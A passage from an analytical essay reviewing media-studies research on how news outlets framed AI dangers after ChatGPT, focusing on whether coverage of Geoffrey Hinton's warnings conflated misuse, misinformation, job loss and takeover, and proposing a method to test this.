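| Jobs | 6 | 5 | 11 | 16 |
| Crime and cheating | 9 | 4 | 17 | 16 |
| A specific reported case | 6 | 0 | 11 | 7 |
| Unspecified or broad | 26 | 32 | 56 | 61 |
| All sentences with AI as the danger | 70 | 62 | 128 | 135 |

Unspecified danger was the largest group in both periods, and it roughly doubled. Ryazanov and colleagues conclude that phrases such as "AI risks" that don't specify the risk became more frequent. Their counts support that, but the number of sentences presenting AI as any kind of danger also doubled. As a share of those sentences, unspecified danger rose from 37% to 44% for one reader and fell from 52% to 45% for the other. The news therefore contained many more vague warnings after ChatGPT, but there is no clear sign that a typical warning became vaguer.

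Among sentences presenting AI as a danger, the share about danger to humanity fell from about a third to about a quarter, though the samples were so small that the drop could be due to chance. The share of articles mentioning artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can, stayed at about 1.9%. Stories about such AI therefore increased after ChatGPT's release mainly because AI coverage increased overall.

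An article can include a vague sentence about AI's dangers without conflating them, because it may name each danger separately elsewhere, as Metz's article did under its general headline. Researchers who code single sentences cannot tell whether the surrounding text does this.

The study also provides little evidence about Hinton in particular. Ryazanov and colleagues never mention him, and their data end 30 days after his departure became public. They combine those 30 days with the previous five months, which included the launch of GPT-4 and the pause letter. They left out the New York Times because it charges for access, so their data exclude Metz's article but include sites that repeated it. They state that they cannot show what caused the changes they found.

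### Categories that combine the dangers

Studies that sort AI news by type of risk often group worries that Hinton kept apart into one category.

In *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, Roe and Perkins (2023) collected 671 headlines about AI from British newspapers between January and May 2023. The monthly number rose from 38 to 195. They classed 248 headlines (37%) under "Impending Danger", the most common theme. Another 173 explained the technology, 89 were about its possible benefits, and 77 were about its possible harms.

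The study's examples of impending danger include a Daily Mail headline about AI putting a quarter of jobs at risk, an Independent headline in which Elon Musk warned of "annihilation", and a Telegraph headline about "significant harm" that didn't specify who would be harmed. The 37% figure therefore measures alarm without distinguishing fears of unemployment from fears of extinction. Because the category already combines these risks, researchers can't use it to determine whether newspapers conflated them.

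Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used finer categories and a larger sample. They had GPT-4o summarise the harms described in 16,312 articles published between January 2022 and October 2024, from 27 countries in six regions. The model then sorted the harms into categories, and an article could fall into more than one.

| Category | Share of articles |
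|---|---|
| Societal risks | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related risks | 32.9% |
| Cognitive risks, such as relying on AI too much | 14.2% |
| Content safety risks, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% |
| Environmental risks | 1.9% |

The top two were in the same order in every region. Existential risks reached 9% in Europe and the Middle East and were least common in Africa. The team began with twelve categories but reported only the six in which the model caught at least 70% of the cases that people had identified.

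Economic harms, including lost jobs, appeared in about a quarter of the articles worldwide, but none of the 15 headlines about Hinton mentioned job loss, while four mentioned AI takeover. Much of this difference arose because Hinton kept steering interviews towards takeover.

The same three researchers used a different list of risks in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, which compares 12,385 articles from the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The share of articles about misuse ranged from 31.1% in the United States to 38.6% in Australia, and the share about socioeconomic and environmental harms ranged from 25.1% in Israel to 44.6% in South Africa. Takeover was included in a broader category, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which made up 20% of the American articles. In this category, left-leaning American outlets reported that ChatGPT's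 safeguards were easy to break, while right-leaning ones reported that AI might annihilate humankind.

Outlets also differed in what they meant by misuse. Right-leaning outlets worried about officials making AI "woke", and left-leaning outlets worried about AI pushing a far-right agenda on social media. Neither worry is much like Hinton's example of a leader who builds robot soldiers.

The next table shows where each study would put Hinton's worries, judging by the researchers' definitions and examples.

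| Study | Misuse | False content | Job loss | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Hekman, risk search | Cyber-war and cyber-crime | Information disorder | No category | No category |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | Crime and cheating, for most cases | No category of its own | Jobs | Danger to humanity |
| Roe and Perkins | Negative capabilities or impending danger | Negative capabilities or impending danger | Impending danger | Impending danger |
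| Allaham and colleagues, six regions | Split among societal, legal and content safety risks | Societal | Societal | Existential |
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | Malicious actors and misuse | Malicious actors or misinformation | Socioeconomic and environmental | AI system safety, failures and limitations |

The categories suit the researchers' purposes, such as advising regulators. But even perfect categories would show only which dangers an article mentions. In both comparisons by Allaham and colleagues, articles that reported any harm reported about three on average. An article that explained three harms separately would get the same score as one that treated them as one.

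### Why the studies disagree about tone

Other researchers describe AI news as positive or cautious, which seems to contradict the studies that found alarm. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* summarises research showing that industry sources led the coverage and reporters often took their claims at face value. In a British study from 2018, nearly 60% of articles were tied to companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A review of 30 studies found that most described coverage as largely positive.

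*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analysed 208 articles from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. Benefits were more prominent in 46% of the articles and drawbacks in 37%. The most common complaint, found in 53%, was that AI did not work well enough. Only five articles mentioned massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Nine in ten articles were mainly about the present.

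The dates explain much of the disagreement. Vicsek and colleagues published in 2026 but studied articles from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT, and most of the research that Nielsen summarises also covers news from before its release. Coverage in the same newspapers could have been calm in 2021 and alarmed in 2023. Attention to risk had already risen and fallen before then. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a study of Swedish news, cites a finding that 47% of articles focused on AI explicitly addressed risks, but that such mentions had declined by 2020 and 2021. A study of 30 years of New York Times coverage, summarised in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024), found that fear of losing control of AI was growing by 2017, although the overall tone was optimistic.

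The result also depends on which newspapers were sampled. The Wall Street Journal supplied 100 of the 208 American articles, and benefits dominated in 58% of its articles, compared with 29% of the Washington Post's. If each of the three papers counted equally, benefits would lead costs by only about 42% to 40%.

Researchers also calculate their percentages from different totals, so their figures can differ and still all be right. Ryazanov and colleagues found danger to humanity in about 17% of the sentences they coded from after ChatGPT's release, but they had selected those sentences for their language of danger. The worldwide figure of 7.2% is a share of articles that reported some harm. Vicsek and colleagues counted all articles with AI as a central topic, including those with nothing negative about it.

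*Less hype, more drama*, a study by João C. Magalhães and Rik Smit in *Digital Journalism*, comes closest to Metz's article in both newspaper and date. According to the University of Manchester, they examined AI coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil. They found that reporters treated AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain. All three papers commonly compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change.

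Readers could also lose sight of the differences between dangers when reports present AI as a single force that nobody can stop, because they then have little reason to ask which harm a labelling law would prevent and which would need research. Hinton made such reporting easier by saying that development would not stop, but he still thought people could do something about each danger. Comparing AI with nuclear weapons can also hide these differences, since the comparison fits takeover and war much better than job loss.

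David Reid, a professor of AI at Liverpool Hope University, told the BBC that the media think of AI "as a single entity", Nielsen reports. His complaint is about mixing technologies rather than risks, but the two habits can reinforce each other. A reporter who uses one word for chatbots, drones and imagined superintelligent systems will find it harder to explain that each is dangerous for a different reason.

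### A few experts and a few reporters

Ten scholars received 70% of the media attention to AI experts in Britain and the United States over 30 years, according to a 2019 study cited by Ryazanov and colleagues. Only 6% of the experts in that study were women, which gives some support to Meredith Whittaker's complaint about whose warnings people hear.

Reporting is also concentrated. Metz wrote more than 200, or at least 6.5%, of the 3,098 articles that Nguyen and Hekman collected from the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo over 11 years. This does not show that Metz had the same share of influence, but it makes other newsrooms' reliance on Metz's May 2023 article less surprising.

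This dependence can spread an error, as when one news agency attributed the pause letter's words about "profound risks" to Hinton and other outlets repeated them. It could also have spread how Metz separated the dangers by time, if more outlets had copied that part. Ten articles with the same mistake may therefore all have copied it from one careless sentence.

Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, examined about 200 British newspaper articles from 2007 to June 2023 that mentioned AI and existential risk. The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk appeared repeatedly, and Hinton joined them in 2023. The physicist Stephen Hawking had distinguished misuse from takeover in 2017, when he said, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." So British newspapers had printed the distinction years before Hinton left Google.

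Vicsek and colleagues found that 56% of the 32 articles that cited a former company employee focused mainly on AI's downsides, compared with 30% of those that cited someone currently at a company. People may be freer to criticise after they leave a company, but reporters writing critical stories also look for people who have left. Either way, negative coverage of Hinton was to be expected because he had just quit Google.

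### What a direct test of conflation would need

A direct test would begin with a transcript of what Hinton said, so that coders could tell when an article attributed the wrong reason to him. They would list each danger in the transcript with the cause, timing and remedy he gave for it, then look for the same items in each article.

| Result | Example from the coverage of Hinton | Is it conflation? |
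|---|---|---|
| The danger appears with its own cause | The Guardian warned of a threat to civilisation even if nobody acts maliciously | No |
| The danger appears without a cause | Metz wrote that AI might threaten humanity "down the road" | No, it is vague |
| The danger is missing | AP left out job loss | No, it is an omission |
| The danger appears with another danger's cause | AP asked what smarter machines would do and answered that malicious people might co-opt them | Yes |

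Existing methods would need some changes to find the last kind. Ryazanov and colleagues analysed only sentences that mention AI by name and ignored pronouns. Their method could easily have missed AP's answer, which refers to the machines as "them", and readers can see the mistake only by reading the question and answer together. A language model that reads whole articles would do better. Allaham and colleagues checked GPT-4o's summaries of 50 articles and found that 48 captured the harms properly. Researchers could also ask such a model to list the cause of each harm, and have people check a sample of its answers against the transcript.

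A test of conflation would need a sample that includes newspapers that charge for access and keeps reprints. Ryazanov and colleagues removed 4,827 duplicates from the 15,539 articles they retrieved, including some with the same text under a new headline. That makes sense in a study of language, but a test of conflation should record each headline separately and count the shared text once, because AP's story under two different headlines is the best available evidence of what a headline adds. The test should also use the headlines as first published.

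A random sample of about 400 distinct articles would be enough for a useful estimate of how often the press conflated two dangers. If one in five articles did so, the estimate would be within about 4 percentage points of the true rate 19 times out of 20. With 15 articles, the margin would be about 20 points. To find out whether coverage of Hinton was unusual, researchers would need a second sample of articles about another scientist who had named several dangers, such as Yoshua Bengio.

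A study of conflation would also have to ask readers what Hinton thought would cause each danger and what he wanted done about it. The headline experiments by Hoes and Gilardi measured how worried people became.
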